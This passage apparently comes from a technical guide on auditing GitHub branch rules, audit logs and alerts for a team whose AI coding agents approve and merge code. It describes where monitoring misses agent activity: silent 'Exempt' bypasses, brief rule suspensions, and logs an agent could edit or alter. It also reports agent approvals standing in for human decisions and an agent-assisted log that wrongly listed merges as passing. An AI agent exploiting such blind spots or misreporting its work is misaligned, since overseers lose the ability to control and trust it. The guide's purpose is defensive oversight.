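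A schedule also matters because the evidence now expires sooner. GitHub used to keep check results for more than 400 days. GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) announced that check results, including those from outside apps, would instead follow the retention period a team sets for CI logs and artifacts. Private DevOps (2026) says the change starts on 1 October and the default period is 90 days. A team that has shortened the period to save storage could lose its evidence within weeks, so the script should save each commit, account, time and result it relied on.

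### What the audit misses

The audit identifies only the account that gave each approval, so all 71 merges that relied on agents' approvals passed it. Establishing who made the decision would require a separate record made through a channel that no agent can use, such as an approval from an account that only a person can access.

The audit also doesn't examine what the required check runs. If someone deletes half the tests, the check can still pass and the change can still merge. Even without tampering, what the check covers changes over time. Bashi split `test` into parallel jobs on 7 October, and the next day added a database security job that runs only after a merge. A pass in September and a pass in late October therefore covered different jobs. Manji suggests keeping a history of the jobs behind the check, which a team can do by recording the workflow file's commit with each audit result.

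The audit does not cover commits that reach main without a pull request, so Manji looked for them by comparing the history of main and production with the list of merged pull requests. Seven commits had gone straight to main, all on 21 and 22 July, while the team was setting up the repository. Every scheduled audit should include this comparison.

A merge can also pass the audit while the rules are off, if it has a valid approval and a passing check. The audit doesn't cover every rule, such as whether the branch was up to date with main. Some failures may also be false alarms. A run may be missing because GitHub has deleted it, and a dismissed review may have been valid when the merge happened. Someone should look into each failure before calling it a bypass.

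### Where GitHub records changes and bypasses

The merge audit can't show when someone changed a rule. That information is in several other places, some of which depend on the team's plan:

| Record | What it contains | Who can use it | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Insights | Passes, failures and bypasses | Public repositories on any plan; private ones on Pro, Team or Enterprise Cloud | Up to a month per request through the API |
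| Audit log in the browser | Changes to settings, with the account and time | Organisation owners | 180 days |
| Audit log API | The same kinds of event, for use by a script | Organisations on Enterprise Cloud | Up to seven months for most events, seven days for Git events |
| Webhooks | A message to the team's own server when an event happens | Repositories, organisations and GitHub Apps | As long as the team keeps the messages |

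Rule Insights is the easiest to read. GitHub (2026) released a dashboard that charts bypasses over time, shows which accounts bypass rules most often and exports the data as a spreadsheet file. GitHub (2023) had already added the approvals and required check results behind each entry. A script can read the same records for the whole organisation, but GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rule suites* says this requires write access to the organisation's Administration permission. Misuse of a token with that access could do far more damage than the bypasses the script is meant to detect. For a small team, having a person read the dashboard once a week is safer.

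The dashboard can miss changes made under GitHub's "Exempt" mode, which *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced for entries on the bypass list. GitHub intends the mode for trusted automation that makes many changes. Unlike an ordinary bypass, which is a deliberate action that leaves prominent signs in the records, an exemption skips the rules silently. An exempt agent could push to main all week without adding a bypass to the chart, so the weekly review should include the bypass list itself.

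According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, the API is available only on Enterprise Cloud, but owners can also search the log in the browser and export it. An owner at Bashi could probably have exported the official history of its rule changes without the API, since the log's 180 days would have covered the whole study. The browser shows only three months unless the owner enters a date range. GitHub stops an export at 100 MB or ten minutes, so filtering by repository and event type helps.

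Owners can also search the log for everything done with a particular access token. If an agent and a person still share an account, giving the agent its own token at least lets owners tell their requests apart. Some events in the log, including submitted reviews, also have an `actor_is_agent` field. A team should check in the scratch repository that GitHub sets this field for the agent the team uses before relying on it.

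### Which events should raise an alert

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* names hundreds of events. A handful are enough to cover the gates:

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| `protected_branch.policy_override` | An administrator overrode a classic rule |
| `protected_branch.update_admin_enforced` | Someone changed whether the rule binds administrators |
| `protected_branch.update_required_approving_review_count` | Someone changed the required number of approvals |
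| `repository_ruleset.update` or `.destroy` | Someone edited or deleted a ruleset; an edit's record includes changes to the bypass list |
| `repository_branch_protection_evaluation.disable` | Someone disabled the repository's branch protections |
| `repo.set_workflow_permission_can_approve_pr` | Someone changed whether CI jobs may create and approve pull requests |

Refused pushes appear as `protected_branch.rejected_ref_update`. They don't need an urgent alert, because the rule worked, but repeated refusals from an agent's account are worth investigating. The agent may be stuck on a task that needs a permission it lacks.

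Teams without the audit log API can get alerts from webhooks. GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* describes the `branch_protection_rule` event, which reports activity on classic rules. GitHub also sends `branch_protection_configuration` when someone disables all of a repository's protections. An app needs only read access to Administration to subscribe to either event. A team that uses rulesets should also subscribe to ruleset changes, then edit a rule in the scratch repository and confirm that the alert arrives.

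Alerts should go to two people, at least one of whom doesn't direct the agents. Alerts sent only to Bashi's technical lead would have reached the person whose account was making the changes, and an agent session might have read them first. Agents should therefore have no access to the channel that receives the alerts or to its stored copies. The recipient compares each alert with the planned changes and any emergency record. If nothing matches, the recipient restores the rule, revokes the credential that made the change and runs the merge audit over the period when the rule was off.

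### Short suspensions and unreliable logs

The team needs alerts for settings changes as well as a daily script that compares the current settings with a saved copy. Many teams would run only the script, which catches a rule that someone forgot to turn back on but can easily miss a brief suspension. Bashi suspended the approval rule for ten seconds on 29 September, and a check at a random moment each day would have had about one chance in 8,640 of noticing. Even a check every minute would have had only one chance in six. GitHub can send an alert for each change, even if another change quickly reverses it.

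A log that agents help to write isn't an independent check, because it can contain the same mistake that let a merge through, as happened when Bashi's change log listed four merges as green.

An agent that can edit the log could leave out an event or alter an old entry, by accident or on purpose. The same applies to transcripts on the agent's machine and to a session number that the agent types into its own review. These records are still useful for explaining why something happened, and Manji used them this way while checking every gate result against GitHub's records. To confirm that an event happened, the team needs records that the agent's credentials can't change, such as GitHub's audit log or webhook messages stored on a separate server.

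### When to repeat the test

| After a change to | Repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent's token, app, account or environment | The whole test |
| A branch rule, bypass list or owner team | The attempts to push, merge and approve |
| A CI job | A failing run of each job, to confirm that `gate` blocks the merge |
| GitHub's features or the team's plan | Every attempt that the change could affect, and a trial alert |

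Changes to CI jobs are easy to overlook because they seem like ordinary maintenance. If someone forgets to list a new job in `gate`, deliberately breaking that job in the scratch repository reveals the mistake in one run.

New platform features can change the meaning of settings that nobody on the team has touched. In May, for example, GitHub began allowing individual users on the bypass lists of repository rulesets (GitHub, 2026). A team reviewing a bypass list now has to look for individual accounts, including the agent's, as well as roles, teams and apps. One person should read GitHub's announcements each month and decide whether any of them requires a new test. Because that person will sometimes miss one, the team should also run the whole test every three months, even if nothing seems to have changed.
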